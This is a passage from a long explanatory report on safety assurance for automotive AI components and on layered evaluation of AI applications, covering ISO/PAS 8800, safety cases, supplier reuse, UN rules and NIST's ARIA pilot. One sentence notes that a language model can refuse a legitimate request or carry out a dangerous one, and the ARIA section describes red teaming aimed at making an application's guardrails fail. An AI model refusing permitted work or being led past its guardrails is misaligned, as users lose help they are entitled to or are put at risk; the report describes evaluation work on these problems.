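This probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs on real roads, which nobody knows exactly. Engineers instead measure the failure rate on a test set, usually giving each example equal weight, so the estimate is wrong if the mixture of inputs in the test set differs from that on real roads.

Suppose a detector misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 2 percent at night. If it encounters a tenth of its pedestrians at night, it misses 0.29 percent overall. On a test set with only 1 percent night images, its measured miss rate would be about 0.12 percent, less than half the true rate, even if every label were correct.

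Burton would therefore combine the measured failure rate with three other kinds of evidence. Engineers would study the network's weaknesses directly, for example by checking whether its errors come in runs, or whether it is right 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. They would measure what share of errors the safeguards catch in operation. They would also justify design choices, such as the selection of training data.

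The paper has no experiments, so it shows how such evidence could fit together but does not show that any detector has enough of it. Burton expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible unless engineers narrow what they require of the component.

### A battery estimator and its monitor

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, divided the requirements for a network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car can overcharge the battery, which may overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The estimator has no cameras or other complex sensors, so the team needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

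The design uses a common pattern in which a simple monitor supervises a complex component. The network estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. The monitor, which contains no AI, uses voltage and temperature to block any estimate that could lead to dangerous overheating. Engineers can then place the most demanding safety requirements on the monitor, which is much easier to analyse than the network.

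The network is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene however the network might fail. To check this, the team took the sensor failures and countermeasures listed in ISO 26262 and assigned the countermeasures to the monitor or the network.

| Failure of the estimate | Checks for the monitor | Work that remains for the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the valid range | Reject implausible values | Verify the response to invalid inputs |
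| Constant offset | Compare redundant inputs and related sensors; reject implausible values | Run test patterns with known answers |
| Stuck at a valid value | Compare redundant inputs | Run test patterns; watch for the failure in operation |
| Oscillation | Compare related sensors | Watch for the failure in operation |

All four failures appear in both columns, so the monitor reduces the burden on the network but doesn't remove it. Conventional tests can provide evidence for the monitor's checks. The work in the right-hand column needs ISO/PAS 8800, including evidence that the training data are representative and stay valid as the car is used.

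The team then tested how a network trained by other researchers responds to faulty sensor readings. The network makes each estimate from 300 consecutive readings. From the start of a discharge, the team fixed one binary digit (bit) of one input at 0 or 1 and compared the new estimates with the originals. They tested both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, which makes 372 different faults.

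Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by faults in current and then temperature. The size of the disturbance in the data did not reliably predict its effect on the estimates. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, but doing so to temperature changed the estimates least, which suggests that the network's estimates depend little on temperature.

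Some faults had no effect until the battery reached a particular charge level. The inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1, and fixing bit 11 at 1 quadruples a value between 0.25 and 0.5 but leaves a value between 0.5 and 1 unchanged. In the voltage readings, this fault did not affect the estimates until the charge fell to about 44 percent, when the scaled voltage dropped below 0.5. A test that stopped at half charge would have missed it. Faults in bit 12 had their largest effects above about 73 percent charge when they were in the current readings, and below about 33 percent when they were in the temperature readings.

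A monitor would also need different checks for the two faults. The bit 11 fault turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which is off the scale, so a range check would catch it. Fixing bit 10 at 0 turns 0.8 into 0.05, which is a valid reading, so the monitor would have to compare it with an earlier reading or one from another sensor to notice the fault.

These experiments combine both kinds of cause. A stuck bit is a malfunction, but the size of the resulting error depends on what the network has learned. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a physical equivalent, in which a cracked lens (a hardware fault) lets in moisture that condenses (an environmental effect). The paper places such combinations where the two standards meet.

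The study is small. The team trained the network on data from six discharge cycles and tested it only while the battery was discharging, although overcharging is the main danger. They used room-temperature data, on which the network performs well, so the results give little information about insufficiencies that a cold or ageing battery might expose. The results show why the estimator needs a monitor, but the team has not yet tested the one they propose.

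### Where the component targets come from

ISO/PAS 8800 starts from safety requirements for the AI system. Hazard analysis is outside its scope and belongs to the work on the whole vehicle.

Werling and colleagues object that this assumes the hardest step is already done. They describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. To use ISO/PAS 8800, a company must already have turned an acceptable risk for the car into targets for each component, such as a maximum miss rate for the pedestrian detector. In their view, ISO 21448 calls for this step but is vague about how to do it. *What's Really Different with AI?* identifies the same gap between vehicle-level analysis and analysis of AI components.

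Werling and colleagues illustrate the relationship with a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited sample, the team estimates their probabilities of failure as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

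*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This is about one failure in 90,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the three sensors as a single unit, the company would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

This benefit depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to all three sensors, perhaps because the same people labelled the training data for each and overlooked the same unusual postures. The probability of failure rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal it, because they have about a 90 percent chance of including no such pedestrian.

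The objection fairly describes the work a company faces, though it applies more to ISO 21448 than to ISO/PAS 8800, which covers only the AI system. Werling and colleagues offer their own simulation-based method to fill the gap. They wrote about a BMW product with BMW's involvement, and they warn that they simplified the numbers in their examples.

### Language models and value alignment

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning inside vehicles. It does not cover the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, although engineers may use it as a reference if they have no other guidance.

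This focus leaves little room for value alignment, which matters a great deal for language models. ISO/PAS 8800 defines it as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect the system to do. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models given control of a car, found only a few short sections on it. Designers of a pedestrian detector can express most of what they want through labelled images, but a language model has to interpret open-ended requests. It can refuse a legitimate request or carry out a dangerous one while its software runs correctly.

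The document suggests several methods for value alignment, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour), ethical frameworks, written instructions about values, and reward modelling, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. A car maker that buys a general-purpose model can test it and write its instructions, but reward modelling is expensive and the provider usually does it. Feakins and colleagues add that written instructions remain unproven in safety-critical uses until engineers test them in the setting where they will be used.

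### The planned revisions

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, and the 2024 edition remains available. The revision is continuing, although ISO's catalogue entry also lists two abandoned proposals for a new version. One of them, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have been another publicly available specification, and ISO closed it in March. On 7 October, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

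Both projects are at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage in ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*. Neither is close to publication. Work on a companion report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, includes an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO published the document in April 2025 and registered a project to revise it that December, also at stage 20.00.

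The new AI safety projects may change how car makers classify the errors of learned components. The scope of the 2024 document lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately, while the scopes of the new projects refer only to "AI errors". These scopes do not specify whether the later parts will still treat malfunctions and insufficiencies separately.

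## How is evidence about a component reused in the safety case for a whole vehicle?

A supplier that sells the same camera to several car makers usually tests it before knowing which cars will contain it. Each car maker still needs a safety case for its own car, and can reuse the supplier's results only if it shows that they apply to that car.

Suppose a supplier sells a camera unit that uses a neural network to detect vehicles. A car maker installs it in a car that drives itself on motorways at up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car has to stop if a stationary vehicle is blocking its lane.

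### An argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the safety researcher Tim Kelly originally proposed. A goal in GSN is a claim that needs support. A strategy explains how several smaller goals together support a larger one. A solution points to evidence, such as a test report, and a context element records the conditions in which a claim applies. In a diagram, each kind of element has its own shape, and arrows connect the goals to their support. As text, the argument for the stationary vehicle might look like this:

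- Goal 1: The car stops before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane.
  - Context: Motorways, by day and night, on dry and wet roads, at up to 30 metres per second.
  - Strategy: Follow the chain of events from detection to braking.
    - Goal 2: The camera unit reports the vehicle from at least 100 metres away, if the assumptions in its safety manual hold.
      - Solution: The supplier's safety case and test reports.
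    - Goal 3: Those assumptions hold in this car.
      - Solution: Installation measurements and road tests.
    - Goal 4: A report at 100 metres leaves enough room to stop.
      - Solution: Braking calculations and track tests.
    - Goal 5: The planning software and the brakes respond correctly to the report.
      - Solution: Software tests and an analysis of hardware failures.

Goal 2 is the reused part. Engineers can divide a GSN argument into modules, so the car maker can refer to a goal in the supplier's safety case without copying the argument behind it. The supplier can't provide the evidence for Goals 3 and 4, which depend on the car.

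Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, warn that for automated vehicles it is no longer enough to collect the documents from each stage of development. Someone also has to explain how each document supports the claim of safety. They separate the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. The supplier's test results belong to the argument about risk, while the reasons for trusting those results, such as an independent check of the labels on the test images, belong to the argument about confidence.

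*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) notes that GSN offers little guidance on whether evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made. The paper builds on Assurance 2.0, a newer method that adds explicit counterarguments called defeaters. "The supplier tested only behind clean windscreens" would be a defeater for Goal 2. The car maker would have to answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

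Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that engineers should develop the safety argument together with the car, starting in the concept phase. They cite earlier work which found that teams that gather evidence first tend to build the argument around it, a bias that has contributed to severe incidents in aviation. This mistake is easier to make with reused components, because the supplier's reports exist before the car maker has decided what it needs to prove.

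The argument also has to cover both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the automotive group's 2019 guidelines dealt only with the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. The group published a separate argument for the intended function a year later.

### Developing a component before the car is known

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a safety element out of context, which is a component built to assumed safety requirements before anyone knows which product will contain it. For the camera unit, the work would run as follows:

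1. The supplier imagines a typical use and writes down its assumptions, such as where the camera sits and how fast the car travels.
2. It assumes the safety requirements that a car maker would set, including an integrity level (ASIL). One requirement might be to report stationary vehicles from 100 metres away.
3. It develops the unit and tests it against those requirements.
4. It publishes a safety manual, which lists what the unit guarantees, how it can still fail, and the assumptions of use (the conditions an integrator must meet for the evidence to hold).
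5. The car maker analyses the hazards of its own car and compares the resulting requirements with those the supplier assumed.
6. It checks every assumption of use against the car.
7. Where something doesn't match, it changes the car, asks the supplier to change the unit, or shows that the difference is harmless. It then tests the unit in the car.

The sixth and seventh steps might produce a record like this one:

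| Assumption in the safety manual | What the car maker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The camera sits 1.2 to 1.6 metres above the road | It sits at 1.4 metres | The assumption holds |
| The glass in front of the lens stays clean | The wipers miss that corner of the windscreen | The car maker moves the camera |
| The car responds to the unit's fault signal within half a second | The planning software ignores the signal | The car maker changes the software and tests it |

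A supplier can't complete the vehicle's safety case alone. For example, even if a unit detects its own failures perfectly, its fault signal protects nobody if the car does not respond to it.

When a car maker and a supplier develop a component together, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement between them. The agreement names the people responsible for safety at each company and records which company does each analysis and test, which results they exchange and who approves them. For the camera unit, it could state that the supplier analyses failures inside the unit and the car maker analyses dirt on the windscreen. It could also require the supplier to give notice before retraining the network.

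A supplier that develops a unit to sell off the shelf has no customer during development with whom to make such an agreement, so the safety manual must contain more of the information. Neither document is evidence that anyone did the work well. For example, a car maker can do the windscreen analysis badly even when the agreement assigns it to them.

### The logic of the contract

The supplier's promise has the same form as Burton's contract for a learned component. Here A stands for the assumptions in the safety manual and G for the report from 100 metres away:

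A ⇒ G

The supplier's tests support only this statement. Let U stand for the car's actual conditions of use, R for the guarantees of its other parts, and S for the safety goal. The car maker also has to show that

U ⇒ A and (G and R) ⇒ S

The assumptions must hold wherever the car is used, and the guarantee, together with the other parts, must be enough to achieve the safety goal. These conditions are Goals 3 and 4 in the example. If either is false, the car can crash even though the camera unit satisfies its contract.

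A short calculation tests whether the guarantee is enough. A car travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres to stop, so a report at 100 metres is early enough. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 128 metres and would hit the stationary vehicle, even though the unit worked as its manual specifies. The car maker could limit the speed on wet roads to 25 metres per second, which reduces the distance to about 91 metres, and change the context of Goal 1 to match.

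The assumptions deserve as much attention as the component. The probability that the guarantee fails is at most

P(not G) ≤ P(not G | A) + P(not A)

Suppose the supplier's tests show that the unit misses no more than one vehicle in a million while the assumptions hold. If dirt covers the lens in one encounter in a thousand, the unit might miss the vehicle in all of those encounters. The dirt could then cause a thousand times as many misses as the supplier measured, and more testing with a clean lens would not reduce them.

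Two components can also rely on the same assumption. If the car has a backup sensor behind the same windscreen, its manual may also require clean glass. Each supplier's safety case can be sound, yet a splash of mud would void both guarantees at once, in what is called a common-cause failure. The suppliers are unlikely to notice the shared assumption because neither has any reason to read the other's manual, but the car maker has both manuals.

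### AMLAS and the tests of a learned component

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, starts with safety requirements that engineers have allocated from the surrounding system to the learned component. A team using AMLAS works through six stages and builds part of the safety case in each. It sets the scope, writes requirements for the model, manages the data, trains the model, verifies it and deploys it. According to Loba and colleagues, the results of each stage fill in a ready-made GSN pattern.

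The second stage turns a requirement about the road into one that engineers can test on images. The system requirement is that the camera unit must report a stationary vehicle from 100 metres away. With a lens whose focal length equals the width of 2,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall appears 2,000 × 1.5/100 = 30 pixels tall at that distance, so the network must find vehicles 30 pixels tall. It also needs a robustness requirement, such as finding them in low sun, and a limit on how many frames in a row it can miss a vehicle.

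These requirements determine the data. The team needs enough images of small, distant vehicles in every kind of light the unit will operate in. AMLAS also calls for separate verification data that the developers do not see during training, so they can't tune the network to the final test.

This traceability shows when old evidence stops applying. If the supplier fits a wider lens that halves the size of objects in the image, the same car is only 15 pixels tall at 100 metres. The unchanged network would still pass its old test, but that test no longer supports the 100-metre claim.

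Chen and colleagues list several limits of AMLAS. The evidence it requires takes a lot of effort to produce, and teams do most of the work by hand. The method also concentrates on development, and although it includes monitoring after release, it does not fully deal with components that keep learning while in use.

### UL 4600 and evidence from the field

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case and sets criteria for judging whether it is acceptable. Loba and colleagues point out that the standard does not prescribe a process or requirements for constructing the argument. A company can therefore use GSN or another format, and can combine UL 4600 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

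Under UL 4600, a component can have its own safety case if the assumptions in that case are explicit and the safety case for the complete vehicle shows that they hold. Under the standard, companies should also keep checking their claims after release, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold that a claim in the safety case depends on.

For the camera unit, the car maker could measure how often dirt covers the lens. If the safety case assumes that this happens in at most one encounter in a thousand, but it happens in one in 200 across the fleet, the claim is false, even if nobody has crashed. The car maker then has to correct the argument and probably the car. If the cause lies inside the unit, the car maker also has to tell the supplier, because the supplier's other customers rely on the same evidence. An interface agreement that ends at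 the start of production would not ensure that the supplier receives this information.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so engineers look for measurements that change before a crash. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such indicators to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, summarises the results. The test used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The time remaining before a collision scored 0.832. Automated cars may get into dangerous situations in different ways from human drivers, so the indicators' thresholds would need checking on data from automated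 fleets.

### Is one design easier to analyse than every possible use?

McDermid and colleagues doubt that developing components out of context saves as much work as it is supposed to. A component may have many possible uses, and in their experience analysing all of them is more complex than analysing one actual design.

Their example is a flat electric motor for cars, which one of them advised on. A car might have one at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. A rear-wheel-drive car might have one on the axle or one at each rear wheel. The same fault has different effects in these layouts. If a motor on the axle suddenly drags, it slows both rear wheels about equally, whereas a dragging motor at one wheel can pull the car to that side.

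A supplier who wanted to cover all four layouts would have to analyse 26 combinations of failed motors: 15 for the four-motor layout, 7 for the three-motor layout, 3 for the two-motor layout and 1 for the single motor. A car maker with one motor on the rear axle would have to analyse only one. This count leaves out the car's weight, its tyres and the road.

The best reply is that the supplier can make a narrower promise about the motor alone. For example, it can promise that the turning force never differs from the commanded value by more than 5 percent for longer than 50 milliseconds, and it can test this on a bench without knowing the layout. Each car maker then works out what such an error would do in its own car, so nobody has to analyse all 26 cases.

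This reply answers much of the objection, but the supplier still has to choose the limits of 5 percent and 50 milliseconds in advance. A car with a motor at each wheel may need tighter limits than one with a motor on the axle. If the supplier guesses wrongly, the car maker has to add its own monitor or buy a different motor.

The reply also works best when a component has a simple boundary. A motor affects the car mainly through its turning force, which engineers can measure. The camera unit's performance depends on everything that might appear in front of the lens, so its assumptions are harder to write and check, and those of a general-purpose AI model are harder still. McDermid and colleagues give one example from experience and do not compare costs, so deciding when reuse stops being worthwhile is still a matter of judgement.

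### What regulators require

To get approval under the UN's new rules for automated driving, a manufacturer needs a safety case, which an authority or an assessor reviews. The rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that may ask a person to take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system and has to report significant safety events after release.

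The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that they set no single performance figure. Manufacturers must still show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, according to UN News (2026). This requirement affects suppliers whose evidence comes from simulation.

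There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include Japan and the EU, and countries that apply the regulation must recognise each other's approvals. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China, and is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the global regulation, and must give its reasons if it decides it can't.

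Governments voted for both texts in June 2026, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. That many objections seem unlikely. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted in June, unanimously backing the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

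The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk during its lifetime. China published a mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The United States is taking comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

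In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA welcomes the UN rules as a clearer route to market for perception systems, control software and safety evidence. CLEPA represents parts suppliers, who stand to gain from such a route. But approvals under Regulation No. 185 are for vehicles, so a supplier can't yet get a single approval for a driving system and use it to sell that system to several car makers.

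A British paper from October 2026 discusses changing this by approving the driving system as a separate technical unit, as regulators already do with some other parts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper says this should avoid repeated assessments of the same system in different vehicles. It also lists problems similar to McDermid and colleagues' objection: the requirements are hard to split between the two companies, one company might withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility could be unclear. The paper suggests that both companies meet the safety management requirements and still validate the system in each vehicle.

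Another British paper points out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching provision for assessing them. The European Commission has proposed making it clearer how problems found in the field lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. The group that will work on such changes is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the GlobalAutoRegs agenda includes the safety-case provisions.

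Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. It worries that investigators may not be able to reproduce such a model's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. These systems also make evidence harder to reuse. A car maker can check a contract for a camera unit that reports stationary vehicles, but an end-to-end model may have no separate part that reports them.

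## What do layered AI evaluation frameworks test, and what do they leave out?

A car maker starts from a hazard, such as a failure to brake, and works out what evidence it needs about each part. Most people who evaluate AI start from tests instead. Several groups have arranged those tests in layers, because a model's benchmark score gives little information about what happens when people use a product built on the model.

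In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites the proposal as a prominent example of wider calls for evidence from real use.

An evaluator at the capability layer would check whether the pharmacy chain's assistant gives answers that match the leaflets. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator would find out whether customers understand the answers and what they do next. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, such as people consulting pharmacists less often.

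### How ARIA works

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a research programme to measure what happens when people use AI applications. Organisations submit complete applications, and NIST arranges the testing. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three stages. Testers hold conversations with the application, annotators label the transcripts, and NIST turns the results into scores.

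The first stage has three levels of testing. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes each level by the questions it should answer. The examples in this table come from a meal-planning application's prompts and instructions, which NIST (2025) published after the pilot.

| Level | Who tests | Main questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
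| Model testing | Usually one engineer running scripted prompts | Do the application and its safeguards work as claimed? | Eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including one from a user with a nut allergy |
| Red teaming | People trying to make the safeguards fail | How many violations can they cause, and in what conditions? | Get the application to put a forbidden ingredient in a recipe |
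| Field testing | People using the application normally | What does ordinary use expose people to, and what would they do next? | Plan a meal for your own diet, then rate how likely you are to cook it |

NIST used three scenarios, each representing a broader risk. TV Spoilers tests whether an application can discuss a series without revealing what happens after a given episode, and represents the risk of revealing dangerous or private information. Meal Planner represents the risk that an application serves some groups of people worse than others. Pathfinder, a travel planner, represents the risk of confident false statements.

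For each scenario, NIST specifies what the application should provide and what it should withhold, and failing at either is a violation. For example, an application fails if it reveals a show's ending or refuses to describe an episode the user has already seen.

Stand-ins let NIST run tests without handling dangerous material or personal data, and reuse those tests for years. But someone has to show that the stand-in resembles the real danger, as with simulated lorries. If an application doesn't reveal the end of *Friends*, that is weak evidence that it would withhold instructions for making a pathogen.

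### What the pilot found

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues. Greenberg and colleagues analysed three pairs of application and task, and report 196 annotated sessions and feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Annotators often found it hard to decide whether an application had violated its guardrails. NIST lists 964 uncalibrated annotations on this question, of which 185 recorded a violation, 445 recorded none and 111 were undecided. In the other 223, the annotator's answer to an earlier question had already ruled out a decision. Among clear decisions, the violation rate was 29 percent in this set and 18 percent in a smaller, calibrated set (49 of 267). The difference suggests that the result depends considerably on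 how annotators apply the question.

NIST combines the evidence in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to the 0 to 10 scale, and summarise the answers to each question.
2. Combine the questions into one score for the expert annotators and one for the testers, using averages, or the median for field testers' answers.
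3. Average those two scores to get a score for the level of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

For the travel planner's red teaming, annotators gave a score of 3.52 and the red teamers gave 2.24, for an average of 2.88. This average became the overall score because it was higher than the scores for the other two levels.

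| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning, on a proprietary model | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV summaries without spoilers, on an open-source model | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning, on a fine-tuned open-source model | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

These scores are not a ranking of the applications, because each application had a different task and Greenberg and colleagues had not yet measured the uncertainty in the scores.

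The meal planner got its high overall score from the scripted prompts, while the field testers' own answers gave it only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations. Users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first would mean that the application is more dangerous than its users realise, and the third would mean that NIST needs a better script. The scores do not show which of the three explanations is right.

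The averages can also hide a serious danger among minor annoyances. In the annotators' part of the meal planner's field-testing score, superfluous information (7.42) counts as much as guardrail violations (2.50), even though a violation could mean a recipe with nuts for someone allergic to them. If violations had scored the maximum of 10 and nothing else had changed, the field-testing score would have risen only from 2.80 to 3.33, and the overall score would have stayed at 6.30. NIST plans to explore giving some questions more weight.

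Readers can find such problems because CoRIx keeps all the intermediate scores in what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. They also define a strict way to compare two trees with the same structure. If *s*₁(*k*) and *s*₂(*k*) are the scores at point *k* in each tree, then

tree 1 ≤ tree 2 only if *s*₁(*k*) ≤ *s*₂(*k*) for every *k*

By this rule, a new version of the meal planner that violates fewer guardrails but gives more outdated information is neither better nor worse than the old one, so someone has to decide which change matters more.

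NIST's ARIA pilot scored only validity and reliability, although the *ARIA Program Overview* also lists safety and fairness among the qualities of interest. After testing had finished, NIST chose which questions would count towards validity. It sets no pass marks and did not design ARIA for certification.

On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application. Later versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST also has a newer draft framework, TEVV-Athlon. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) presents it as flexible enough for different organisations.

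### Singapore's guidance on testing applications

ARIA's evaluators bring their own scenarios to an application, whereas under official guidance in Singapore, evaluators should derive the tests from the application and its intended use. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, publishes a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. Singapore's AI safety institute adapted the kit's process in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), written for in-house and independent evaluators.

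The institute mainly argues that the same weakness causes different harm in different products. A tendency to make things up may lead a general-purpose model to invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent that can act on its own to pay the wrong refund.

Evaluators therefore begin by listing the application's features, the ways each could fail and the consequences. They also consider which risks existing safeguards do not cover, and what would happen if a safeguard failed. This is close to a car maker's hazard analysis. However, the institute also supplies a list of common risks, such as data leaks and biased recommendations, and a hurried evaluator might consider only those.

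The test environment should match the real product, including its tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but it must not affect live systems. The test questions should match real tasks. Evaluators should test software that writes medical notes by having it summarize consultations instead of answer multiple-choice questions. They should also vary the users and include questions that leave out details.

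That last recommendation could expose the problem with the child's dose in the pharmacy example, because a tester playing a worried parent might well ask about a fever without giving the child's age. The tester would still have to recognise the answer as dangerous, which is one reason the institute wants subject specialists to help grade results. Automated grading by another language model is cheaper, but it can be inconsistent and share the biases of the system being tested.

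To cover all relevant topics, evaluators first map the categories and then draw test cases from each. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a more formal version, with one map of the subject and another of the evaluation process, so that evaluators can see what they have covered and locate failures on the map. Like any specification, though, a map can be incomplete. The map of the pharmacy's customers, for example, could leave out children.

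Singapore AISI suggests two ways to decide whether the results are good enough. Some failures are unacceptable however well the application performs overall, so developers must repair them and test again. For the pharmacy, an adult dose for a child would be one such failure. For other failures, evaluators can compare the application with its previous version, a similar product or a human doing the same job.

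Neither method shows how high the failure rate could be in real use. A new version can make half as many errors as the old one and still make too many. Even after 300 independent, representative tests with no failures, a failure rate as high as about 1 percent remains plausible, by the same calculation used for test driving.

When an application performs poorly, the institute recommends testing its components and reading its logs. If private data leaked, for example, evaluators should check whether the application leaked it while using a tool or while writing its answer, because the two faults need different fixes. The institute lists several unsolved problems, including a lack of benchmarks for particular sectors and the difficulty of comparing results between deployments. It refers evaluators to Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox and Pilot for examples with real products.

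### Evaluations for each role in the supply chain

Singapore's evaluators need access to the whole application, but different companies may control its parts. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, map evaluations to the stages of development and to six roles:

- An AI producer designs and supplies models or other components.
- An AI provider offers AI products or services, including platforms.
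- An AI partner supplies services such as integration, data or auditing.
- An AI deployer makes a system or its outputs available to users.
- An AI user uses or relies on the system.
- An affected entity experiences the consequences of its behaviour.

The role names can be misleading, since OpenAI counts as a producer when it develops a model, and a pharmacy chain with its own assistant is both a provider and a deployer. The user and the person at risk are worth separating because they may be different people. In the child's dose example, the mother is the user but her daughter is the person at risk, so a user satisfaction questionnaire would probably record a success even if the dose was unsafe.

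Xia and Zhu separate component evaluation from system evaluation. Component evaluation covers the data, the model, the safeguards and ordinary software such as the interface. System evaluation also covers the effects of tools, safeguards and users on what the model can do. They give the example of automated parking, where a good object detector does not guarantee safety because the car must also manoeuvre precisely.

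They also distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets its users' needs and expectations. When the pharmacy's assistant gives the mother an accurate adult dose, it passes verification but fails validation.

This framework produces a plan of who should evaluate what, but no scores or test results. Xia and Zhu do not cover the integration of AI components with other software, although they call it critical, and they leave a fully integrated framework to later work. Their paper therefore helps identify missing evaluations, but an integrator would still need a way to combine the results.

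### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream safety" to mean analyzing a product in its context of use, as car makers do. "Upstream safety" is work on a general-purpose model that mostly sets aside particular applications. Their main examples of upstream safety are frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models.

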